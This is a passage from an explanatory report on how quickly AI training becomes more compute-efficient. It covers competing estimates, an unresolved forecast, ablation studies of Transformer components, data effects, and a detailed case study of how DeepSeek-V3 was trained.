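Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, first argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, caused the high estimates. Their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so later models could easily beat them on efficiency. When Scher reran the analysis without both models, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell to 44×. Shah accepted that his original claim was wrong, but still found it significant that removing effectively one influential model, Grok 3, changed the average so much.

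Shah and Scher also disagreed about what the spread of results means. Depending on which compute estimates Scher included, individual levels gave rates from 1.2× to more than 10¹⁶× a year. Shah took this as a sign that the method doesn't work. Scher replied that it shows only that nobody should trust a particular number, and that even the lower results were mostly above the 3× that Scher had previously believed.

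Shah had other reasons to think the method overstates progress. Newer models are more likely to have seen the test questions in training, or to have been prepared for those tests by their developers. They are also more likely to reason at length, which replaces some training compute with compute used for each answer. Scher saw reasoning as ordinary algorithmic progress, much like the Transformer, and argued that the cost of an answer is usually too small to matter for dangerous uses. Shah replied that this cost does matter for the hardest tasks that are economically useful today.

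Reasoning models could explain much of the fast rates. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some benchmarks. That gain came within the short period Scher studied and may not be repeated at the same speed.

By the end, the two held similar views, and Shah agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up progress. Scher also included distilled models, which is appropriate for measuring catch-up progress but makes the rate a poor measure of how fast methods spread.

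### The forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher also predicted that a year later the least compute used to train a model that scores 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much, with an 80 percent interval of 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³, about a thirteenth as much, with an interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

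Changes to the index make both forecasts impossible to score as written. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or less. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three of the tests, removed one and gave more weight to agentic tasks. On 6 August the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63 on the index, so at that point no model had reached 65 with any amount of compute. Raschka notes that scores from different versions can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models, so the lower scores don't mean that models had got worse.

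If version 4.0 shrank all scores in proportion, an old score of 65 became roughly 45. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52, one point less than open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Despite the further changes to the index, a fairly small model had probably passed the equivalent of the old 65 before the deadline.

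Small models can still take a lot of compute to train. If Qwen 3.8 27B uses all its parameters for each token, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen2.5-72B, training took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only a little less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp needed, and it is outside both intervals. To match Scher's central forecast, Alibaba would have had to train the model on just 1.2 trillion tokens, which seems very unlikely.

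But the model probably exceeds the target, and a smaller one may have reached it with less compute, so the forecast is unresolved. Settling it would require running the old version's ten benchmarks on the small models of 2026 and estimating their training compute.

### Evidence for slower rates

Prices offer another way to estimate efficiency. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on benchmarks between April 2024 and October 2025. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

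Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers explain part of that fall. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which should sell for close to the cost of running them because any company can host them. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure as 3.22×, with a 90 percent interval of 1.54× to 6.75×, and treats its closeness to the pre-training estimate as a sign that the two measurements agree.

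The agreement may be a coincidence, because developers can lower prices by training a smaller model for longer, which makes it cheaper to run but raises training compute. The average also combines very different rates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7 for the lowest. The faster rate is more relevant to followers, who are usually trying to match recent models.

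A much larger dataset is harder to reconcile with rapid progress. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the score that good models reach on six benchmarks at each level of pre-training compute. They fitted these score boundaries to older models and checked them against newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models at or below the old boundary was less than two percentage points from what they expected. The boundary rose steadily only in mathematics.

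If compute requirements had fallen tenfold a year for everyone, the boundaries should have moved a long way. One possible explanation for why they didn't is that the boundary describes strong models in general, whereas line fitting follows the model that used the least compute at each capability level. A few exceptionally efficient models would change the fitted line but not the boundary. A few may be enough for open-weight models to catch up, since only one follower needs to publish its weights.

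Efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the usual equation, with separate terms for compute and time, is wrong because better methods have mostly helped large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from training experiments. If they are right, some of the measured progress came from growth in compute.

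### Epoch's best guess

In February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho, lead author on both the 2024 and 2025 papers, gave a best guess that compute requirements fall 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. Unlike most of the other estimates, his is meant to cover all training compute, including the later stages of training. Developers publish too little about those stages for anyone to measure a trend.

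| Source | Models from | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, capability frontier | up to 2025 | 6× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, algorithmic quality | up to 2025 | 9× |
| Scher, median | 2023–2025 | 16× |
| Scher, weighted average | 2023–2025 | 57× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, from inference prices | 2024–2025 | 3× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | all of the evidence | 10× |

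Ho believes the rate is several times a year mainly because quite different approaches all give estimates in that range. Individual cases also fit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a rate of 2× to 5× a year. A rate of 10× a year would compound to a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that algorithmic changes alone could produce such a gain, given how similar the two models are.

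The range matters in practice. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites rates from 3× to 60× and warns that any legal threshold based on training compute would have to keep falling. The lag is less sensitive to the rate. For the earlier example of a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a budget growing fourfold a year, Epoch's interval gives a lag of 5 to 13 months.

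### Do all developers share the gains?

The study of 809 models by Mertens and colleagues is the most direct statistical test of whether better methods reach followers, because it separates the progress that all developers share from the advantages of each company and each model. Their equation is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀(C) + δ_t + ν_j + ε

Here y is a model's MMLU-Pro score, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute. The term δ_t is the progress that all developers share in period t, ν_j is the advantage of company j, and ε is the remainder specific to the individual model. Dividing any of these effects by β_c and raising 10 to the result converts it into a factor of compute.

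Shared progress comes to 7.5× between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. That is about 3.5× a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods, which is close to the estimates for pre-training and prices.

This result is quite fragile. All of the shared gain had appeared by the middle period. Among the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation gives only 2.2×, which is not statistically significant. For the larger half of those models it gives about 50×, largely because the estimated effect of compute is much smaller there. This could mean that new methods help large models more, but 61 models are too few to be confident.

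The company effects are larger. Microsoft and Nvidia each have a roughly 60-fold efficiency advantage over small developers. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to distinguish them from small developers, so the study can't establish how large an efficiency advantage a follower must overcome to match these leading developers. Microsoft's advantage may be easy to copy, since its Phi models relied heavily on synthetic text, which a follower with access to a strong model can also generate.

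Differences between individual models account for 32 to 47 percent of the variation in scores, while shared progress accounts for 3 to 10 percent. Efficiency varies 41-fold within companies, so neither leaders nor followers can expect the same return on compute from every training run.

The compute needed to reach a fixed, low level of performance fell quickly. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6 percent with about 10²³·¹ FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18 percent with 10²¹·⁴, a 50-fold reduction. Even if that reduction took the whole period from January 2023 to March 2025, when the data end, it averages about 6× a year. Including small developers raises the reduction to almost 8,000-fold. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by shrinking a larger model and distilling that model into it, so the 10²¹·⁴ figure leaves out most of the compute that made the result possible.

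### Problems with the compute estimates

The finding that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance depends on some doubtful numbers. For large closed models, Mertens and colleagues had to use estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. These put GPT-4.5, the best model in the data, at 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about one-fortieth of that estimate. If the GPT-4.5 estimate is too high, the study also overstates the share of progress due to compute.

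Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect figures and still found that compute mattered most. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, whose training compute they put at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, about 19 times Epoch's estimate. Their figure is probably higher because they multiply training tokens by all of a model's parameters, while DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts, uses between 5 and 6 percent of its parameters for each token.

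The log-odds of a correct answer rose by about 1.8 between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek-V3, and the study attributes 1.5 of that to extra compute. With Epoch's figure and the same β_c, compute would account for only about 0.5. The estimate that DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers is probably too low for the same reason.

The choice of benchmark affects the size of the gains but not the general pattern. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, shared progress was 11× instead of 7.5×, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models was 186× instead of 41×. Compute still explained about three quarters of frontier performance. The study excludes reasoning models and ends in March 2025, so it can't show whether followers picked up reasoning methods as quickly as earlier methods.

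For open-weight models, the most important limitation may be that many of the 809 models are someone else's weights, trained a little further. Most are on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, and 770 of the leaderboard's models trace back to 211 base models. When a better base model came out, all the models built on it improved at once, and the regression counts this as shared progress. Some of the 7.5× therefore reflects the sharing of finished models, which doesn't require anyone to learn how to train one.

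## Training experiments that compare old and new methods

Researchers can measure a method's effect on training efficiency more directly by training two models on the same data, one with the method and one without, and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. They know both compute figures exactly and don't have to guess which company had better data. These comparisons use very small models because larger ones cost too much to train.

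The most thorough comparison is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which MIT researchers published in November 2025. They wanted to know which inventions produced the roughly 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012–2023.

### Changing one part at a time

The MIT team took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern part at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most parts made little difference. Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent each token's position, gave a compute efficiency gain of 1.44×. A newer activation function gave 1.17×, and the choice of learning-rate schedule changed the result by less than 5 percent. One of the larger gains, 1.87×, came from moving a normalization step earlier in each layer.

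The gains also overlapped. Reverting four parts at once raised the compute requirement only 1.33-fold, whereas it would have risen 3.4-fold if the gains multiplied. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. They also found that papers introducing a method usually report larger gains than later papers that test it. A follower who multiplied all the gains in leaders' papers would therefore greatly overestimate the combined gain.

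These experiments explained less than 10× of the 22,000× total. Published estimates for methods that are hard to test on tiny models, such as mixture of experts, added less than another 10×, which left most of the total unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

The team found much of the rest when it compared designs at several sizes. Before 2017, the usual design for language models was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer uses attention, which lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones, so training can process a whole passage in parallel.

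To reach a loss of 5.3, which took the Transformer about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute. To reach 4.4, which took the Transformer about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 26 times as much. A 2026 revision of the paper raises the first figure to 7.9 and fits these curves:

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss above 1.9 by 19 percent for the Transformer and 14 percent for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute.

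The other scale-dependent innovation was a better way to divide compute between parameters and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any additional compute on parameters. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute uses 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study in 2022 found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the rules perform about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, but at frontier scale the older one needs ten or more times as much compute as the newer one.

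The MIT team extrapolated both effects to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. Modern methods would be 21,400 times as efficient as an LSTM at that scale. The Transformer accounts for 846× of this gain and Chinchilla rebalancing for nearly 10×. Together they make up 91 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The team estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 6,930×, or 2.23× a year. The revision lowers that total to 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year.

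### A follower with a tenth of the compute

Suppose a leader trains a Transformer with 10 units of compute and a follower trains one with 1 unit. If the leader's model is as good as an LSTM trained with 1,000 units, the Transformer multiplies the leader's compute by 100. According to the revised curves, it multiplies the follower's by only about 41. The leader's 10-fold advantage in compute therefore becomes a 24-fold advantage when measured in LSTM compute, even though both use the same method.

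The follower needs only 10 times as much compute to catch up, not 24 times, because its own multiplier rises to 100 when its budget grows tenfold. R in the lag formula is therefore still 10. But g does change, because some of the measured yearly progress comes from the growing benefit of using an old invention on ever-larger budgets. A follower with a budget that stays the same gets none of that progress.

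The MIT paper illustrates this with a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at 2× when compared with ordinary Transformers. The second comparison is the relevant one for a developer that already uses Transformers.

Forethought, a research organization, calculates that the 21,400× gain shrinks to 155× if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. That lowers the average yearly gain between 2017 and 2025 from 3.5× to 1.9×. Nearly all of the 155× comes from the switch to the Transformer, which every serious follower made long ago. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), a follow-up by one of the MIT researchers, reports that their experiments predict a gain of only 2.85× for 2019–2023, after that switch, or about 1.3× a year.

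### Doubts about the extrapolation

The largest models in the experiments used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers more than five orders of magnitude. The revision estimates a total gain of 3,360× for 2012–2023. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction moves that total to 485× or 35,860×. The yearly rate is less sensitive, ranging from about 1.8× to 2.6×.

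The LSTM may also be at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Training settings matter a lot, and turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. If better settings exist for larger LSTMs, the Transformer's true benefit is smaller than the curves suggest.

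The experiments don't test better data or post-training (the stages after pre-training). In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suspected minor inaccuracies because the original paper explained almost all of Ho and colleagues' estimate while leaving out several things that must have helped. The revised total leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained, which is more plausible.

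The efficiency gain from mixture of experts may also depend on scale. The MIT team counts it as a constant 2×, but Forethought cites one study that estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two studies disagree widely on the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with compute.

### Methods that hurt small models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested whether some methods help only when compute is plentiful. They trained small versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps per run. They calculated each method's gain by dividing the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given loss by the number the modified model needed. A value below 1 means the method wasted compute.

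| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The paper calls the first three methods compute-independent and the last two compute-dependent. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some calculations, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Both made the smaller model worse and had almost no net effect on the larger one.

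The results only loosely match the labels. The combined gain from the "independent" methods fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, and neither "dependent" method showed a clear benefit. Some of the figures also conflict. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), which should give a value of at least 1 by the study's definition. The experiment tested only two model sizes, and they were too close together to show what happens at the frontier.

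Sanderson and colleagues used published papers to estimate larger gains, of 20× to 50× for the Transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture of experts. Their co-author Josephson uses such estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) to attribute perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent methods. The exact share is not very reliable, given the MIT team's finding about papers that introduce a method.

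Josephson argues that these methods give companies with a lot of compute a research advantage, because a valuable idea can look useless in a small experiment. Leading labs can run tests on dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal the benefit without a full frontier run. Josephson also reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who thinks researchers can often extrapolate from smaller experiments and notes that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer runs are at frontier scale.

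A follower, though, only has to adopt a method that someone else has already shown to be useful. Forethought adds that scale-dependent methods get easier to discover as compute grows. Even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale, so a company could not have kept the idea to itself for long. If this is typical, then at least once followers have large enough budgets, secrecy may delay them less on the most important methods than on small refinements.

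### Better data

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that fills part of the gap left by the MIT study. The experiment combined seven public training recipes with seven public text collections, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections range from pages linked on Reddit to large, carefully filtered scrapes of the web. The experimenters trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

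Newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. If the two gains were fully independent, they would multiply to 44×, so they overlap considerably, although the experimenters describe them as mostly independent.

Data probably matters more in this experiment than in Ho and colleagues' estimate because the experiment tested models on benchmarks, while the estimate relied on how well models predict a fixed set of Wikipedia articles. Better training text can teach a model to answer more questions without making it much better at predicting those articles.

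Any developer can download all of these collections and recipes, so followers could have had the full 15×. Private data is harder to copy. A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that two openly released model families from 2023 needed about ten times as much compute as DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest ending for a passage. Byrnes suspects that Gopher's much larger collection of books explains the difference, though better training methods could too.

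Careful filtering may also help large models less. Small models have limited capacity, so poor text crowds out useful text, while a large model can learn from almost everything. If so, this kind of progress helps developers with small budgets most, unlike the Transformer, which mainly helped those with large budgets.

### What the measured gains consist of

Byrnes thinks changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing, have produced less than a 10× efficiency gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. The rest of what people call algorithmic progress includes better data, methods for handling long texts, post-training, and optimizations that make a particular training setup run faster. Epoch AI's Anson Ho also accepts that a few scale-dependent changes may explain much of the measured progress.

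Byrnes argues that optimizations can't sustain exponential growth because a chip can't be busy more than 100 percent of the time. They are also easy to count twice. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, drops to 40 percent because of communication delays between chips, and then rewrites its software to get back to 60. An engineer might record a 1.5× improvement, but the company is only using its larger cluster as well as it used the smaller one. Byrnes suspects that this kind of double-counting inflates Amodei's guess that efficiency improves about 4× a year.

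The commenter who brought up Gopher also objected that the MIT study tests only six changes, while the field has produced more than 40. One of the MIT researchers replied that the study covers only 2012 to 2023 and that later methods matter too. Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, doubled one estimate to allow for omitted tricks, so the 10× figure is a rough judgment.

Rates this low would make catching up slow. Take the earlier follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and immediate access to its methods:

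| Yearly efficiency factor g | Follower's budget frozen | Both budgets grow fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (core algorithms) | 8.8 years | 17 months |
| 1.57 (public data and recipes) | 5.1 years | 15 months |

Epoch's best guess of 10× a year gives 12 months and 7.5 months. If both the experiments and that guess are roughly right, most catch-up progress comes from things the experiments leave out, especially post-training, synthetic data and distillation. Forethought thinks the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models is probably scale-dependent too, because a model must already succeed at some tasks before training can reward it. Nobody has measured how the efficiency gain from this reinforcement learning changes with compute.

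### Retraining GPT-2

Two public projects show how cheaply people can now rebuild an old model. In the nanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to be the fastest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat aims to match the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 tests.

| Project | Starting point | Latest record | Reduction | Yearly rate |
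|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun, time | 45 minutes (May 2024) | 6.7 seconds (October 2026) | 400× | 12× |
| nanochat, cost | $43,000 (2019) | about $40 (March 2026) | 1,100× | 2.7× |

The nanochat figures begin with OpenAI's original training, which took 168 hours. In January 2026, Karpathy reported 3.04 hours and $73 in a post quoted by Willison (2026). Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* gives a later record of 1.65 hours, or about $40 at the same hourly price. At that price, the speedrun's cost has fallen from $18 to about 4 cents.

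Cheaper hardware explains part of the nanochat result. Byrnes roughly divides the 600-fold saving Karpathy reported in January into 6× from hardware, 8× from data, 5× from learning algorithms and 2.5× from optimizations. Excluding hardware leaves a 100-fold saving over seven years, or about 1.9× a year.

The speedrun's yearly rate is misleading even though its hardware is fixed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records up to March 2026 by where their ideas came from. Together, the records made training 31 times as fast. Imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0 and new inventions 1.6. Contributors made most of their progress by applying what others had already discovered. This supports the claim that published methods spread easily, but it makes the speedrun a poor guide to how fast new methods appear. Two analyses that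 METR cites, both measured from the original GPT-2, found that compute efficiency grew only 1.6× to 1.7× a year.

The latest record also came from a single unusual change, which cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) gave the model retrieved hints based on n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. Without that step, the average speedup since May 2024 would be about 6× a year. A large model trained on trillions of tokens has far more opportunity to learn such short patterns itself, so the hints may save it much less time.

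Other records depend on settings that work only for one model size, and Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of the innovations are unlikely to scale. Contributors also tune everything for one loss target on one dataset. Frontier developers train much larger models, often with mixture of experts, and must coordinate thousands of chips. The public list omits failed attempts, so it can't show how much research compute the records required.

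Some discoveries made on small models also work on larger ones. Muon, an optimizer invented for the speedrun, later helped train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese open-weight models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that the speedrun's methods help a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost as much as the original small one, though the larger model is still tiny by frontier standards.

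## Case study: how DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less compute

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a useful case because DeepSeek published the weights and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the training in unusual detail. It helps show how much a follower saves by combining many methods in one large training run, which small experiments can't show. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with US export rules.

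Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour). Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000 and post-training 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. The disputed $5.6 million figure is based on this total.

### Many small experts

In an ordinary, or dense, Transformer, each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, which holds most of the parameters. Every token uses all of them. A mixture of experts splits the feed-forward network into many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few. In V3, 58 of the 61 layers have 256 such experts, plus a shared one that every token uses. A component called the router scores the 256 experts for each token, and the layer uses the eight with the highest scores:

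output = u + E_shared(u) + Σ g_i × E_i(u)

Here u is the model's internal representation of the token, E_i is one of the eight chosen experts, and g_i is that expert's score, rescaled so that the eight scores add up to 1.

Epoch AI calculates that the 256 experts in those 58 layers hold about 653 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. For each token, the model uses one in 32 of these expert parameters, or about 20 billion, and nearly all of the other 18 billion parameters. Each token therefore needs about an eighteenth of the arithmetic that a dense model of the same size would need, though the dense model would probably be more capable.

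Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. The chips that hold those experts become a bottleneck, and the other experts learn little. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a number to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers this number by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raises it by the same amount for underused ones. The number affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight their outputs get.

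DeepSeek compared this load-balancing method with the penalty on a model with 229 billion parameters. The method raised the score on school-level math problems from 70.7 to 74.5 percent but lowered the MMLU score from 68.3 to 67.2. In smaller tests, a penalty applied to whole batches of text, instead of to each passage, worked as well as this method. The benefit therefore seems to come from letting experts specialize in particular subjects, whichever way the developer balances the load.

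### Less memory for attention

When a Transformer generates text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token so it doesn't have to recompute them. V3 has 128 attention heads that each use 128 numbers for keys and 128 for values, so storing them all would take 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) instead stores 512 numbers from which the model can rebuild the keys and values, plus 64 for the token's position.

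At two bytes per number, this takes about 70 kilobytes per token across all 61 layers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, compares this with 516 kilobytes for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

MLA makes V3 cheaper to run, but it doesn't reduce the arithmetic in training. Epoch AI points out that it even adds arithmetic when the model writes long texts. MLA may still improve quality, since it beat the usual ways of shrinking the key-value cache in DeepSeek's earlier experiments, though Epoch is unsure how far to trust those results.

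### 8-bit arithmetic

DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit numbers that Meta used for Llama 3.1. The H800 can in theory multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and 8-bit numbers take up half the memory.

Eight bits can represent at most 256 values, which makes rounding a problem. Software normally rescales a whole table of numbers so that the largest fits the format, but a single extreme number can then cause many small ones to be rounded to zero. DeepSeek rescaled the model's intermediate results in groups of 128 and its parameters in blocks of 128 by 128, so an extreme number affects only its own group or block.

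The chips also added up the products too imprecisely. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the running total to a more precise 32-bit format after every 128 products. DeepSeek also kept attention, the router and several other sensitive parts at higher precision.

DeepSeek compared 8-bit and 16-bit training at two model sizes, using about 1 trillion tokens each time, and the losses differed by less than 0.25 percent. Training in 8-bit makes each operation faster but doesn't change the number of operations, so it doesn't reduce training compute as measured in FLOP.

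### Predicting two tokens at once

Language models normally learn to predict one token at each position. During training, V3 also had an extra layer that predicted the token after that, a method DeepSeek calls multi-token prediction. It is meant to help the model learn more from the same text, but it requires slightly more arithmetic per token.

In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, multi-token prediction raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 44.5 to 53.7 percent. But the MMLU score fell from 67.5 to 66.6, and the model's ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed. Multi-token prediction therefore seems to improve particular skills more than it reduces the compute needed for training overall.

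The extra layer has a clearer benefit at inference, where it can predict a token ahead for the main model to check. Between 85 and 90 percent of these predictions are right, which lets V3 generate text about 1.8 times as fast.

### Hiding the communication

Mixture of experts reduces arithmetic but requires moving a lot of data between chips, because DeepSeek had to spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Epoch AI estimated the amount from the size of each token's representation, which is 7,168 numbers of two bytes each and has to reach eight experts in each of 58 layers. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to about 10²⁰ bytes. The transfer takes 11 days if each chip can receive 50 gigabytes a second from other servers.

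The experts' outputs also have to travel back, and the same transfers happen in reverse during the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. Epoch concludes that communication alone could easily have taken longer than the 55 days that pre-training actually lasted.

DeepSeek reduced the traffic between servers by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. The token's representation crosses the slow network once per server, then reaches the experts over the faster links inside that server. Sending the representations to the experts as 8-bit numbers halved that part of the traffic.

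To hide most of the remaining communication time, DeepSeek developed a schedule called DualPipe, which lets a chip compute on one batch of text while the data for another is in transit. Communication would otherwise have taken about as long as computation, so a perfect overlap could halve the training time. In exchange, 20 of each chip's 132 processing units had to handle communication instead of training arithmetic. Chips were still idle for about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step, according to measurements by Zhao and colleagues.

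### Old and new methods

| Method | Main saving | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Many small experts | Training arithmetic | Mixture of experts dates from 1991; DeepSeek published its fine-grained version in January 2024 |
| Load balancing without a large penalty | Idle chips, with less loss of quality | A 2024 paper that DeepSeek counts as its own innovation |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory at inference | DeepSeek-V2 (2024) |
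| 8-bit training | Time per operation, memory, communication | Earlier papers and Nvidia software; new at this scale |
| Multi-token prediction | Training text and inference time | A 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues, which DeepSeek modified |
| DualPipe | Waiting for communication | New, but based on earlier schedules |

The method that saves the most arithmetic was public almost a year before V3. DeepSeek's newest contributions were mostly engineering that made this method practical on chips with slow connections. This history supports the claim that followers can use published methods, but it also suggests that they can't get the full saving just by reading the papers.

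### Is the reported compute plausible?

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, for N parameters and D training tokens, because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and four more when training works out how to adjust it. For a mixture of experts, N counts only the parameters that each token uses, as in the calculations in *ÜberWeb* (2026). For V3 this gives

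6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, so each chip averaged 342 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI assumed a version of the H800 with a peak 8-bit speed of 1,500 trillion operations per second, so the chips ran at about 23 percent of their peak. However, Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek used the faster SXM version. NVIDIA lists a peak of 1,979 trillion for the closely related H100, which would lower the figure to 17 percent.

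Either percentage is easily achievable. The chips could have done several times as much arithmetic in the reported hours, which counts against many people's suspicion that DeepSeek used far more compute than it reported. Epoch is more puzzled that the run took so long, and attributes this to the difficulty of training a mixture of experts.

DeepSeek's later measurements also fit. Zhao and colleagues recorded 385 trillion operations per second. The 6 × N × D rule leaves out comparing tokens with each other in attention, and including it raises the count from 222 billion to 250 billion operations per token, which accounts for the difference. At the speed they measured, 272.8 billion tokens a day, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU hours.

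Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, estimated the compute from general formulas and got 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU hours. Press concludes that V3 still follows the known scaling laws. The close agreement is partly luck. Press counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation instead of two, which lowers the estimate, but also assumes training passages of 32,000 tokens, when DeepSeek used 4,000 in pre-training, which raises it.

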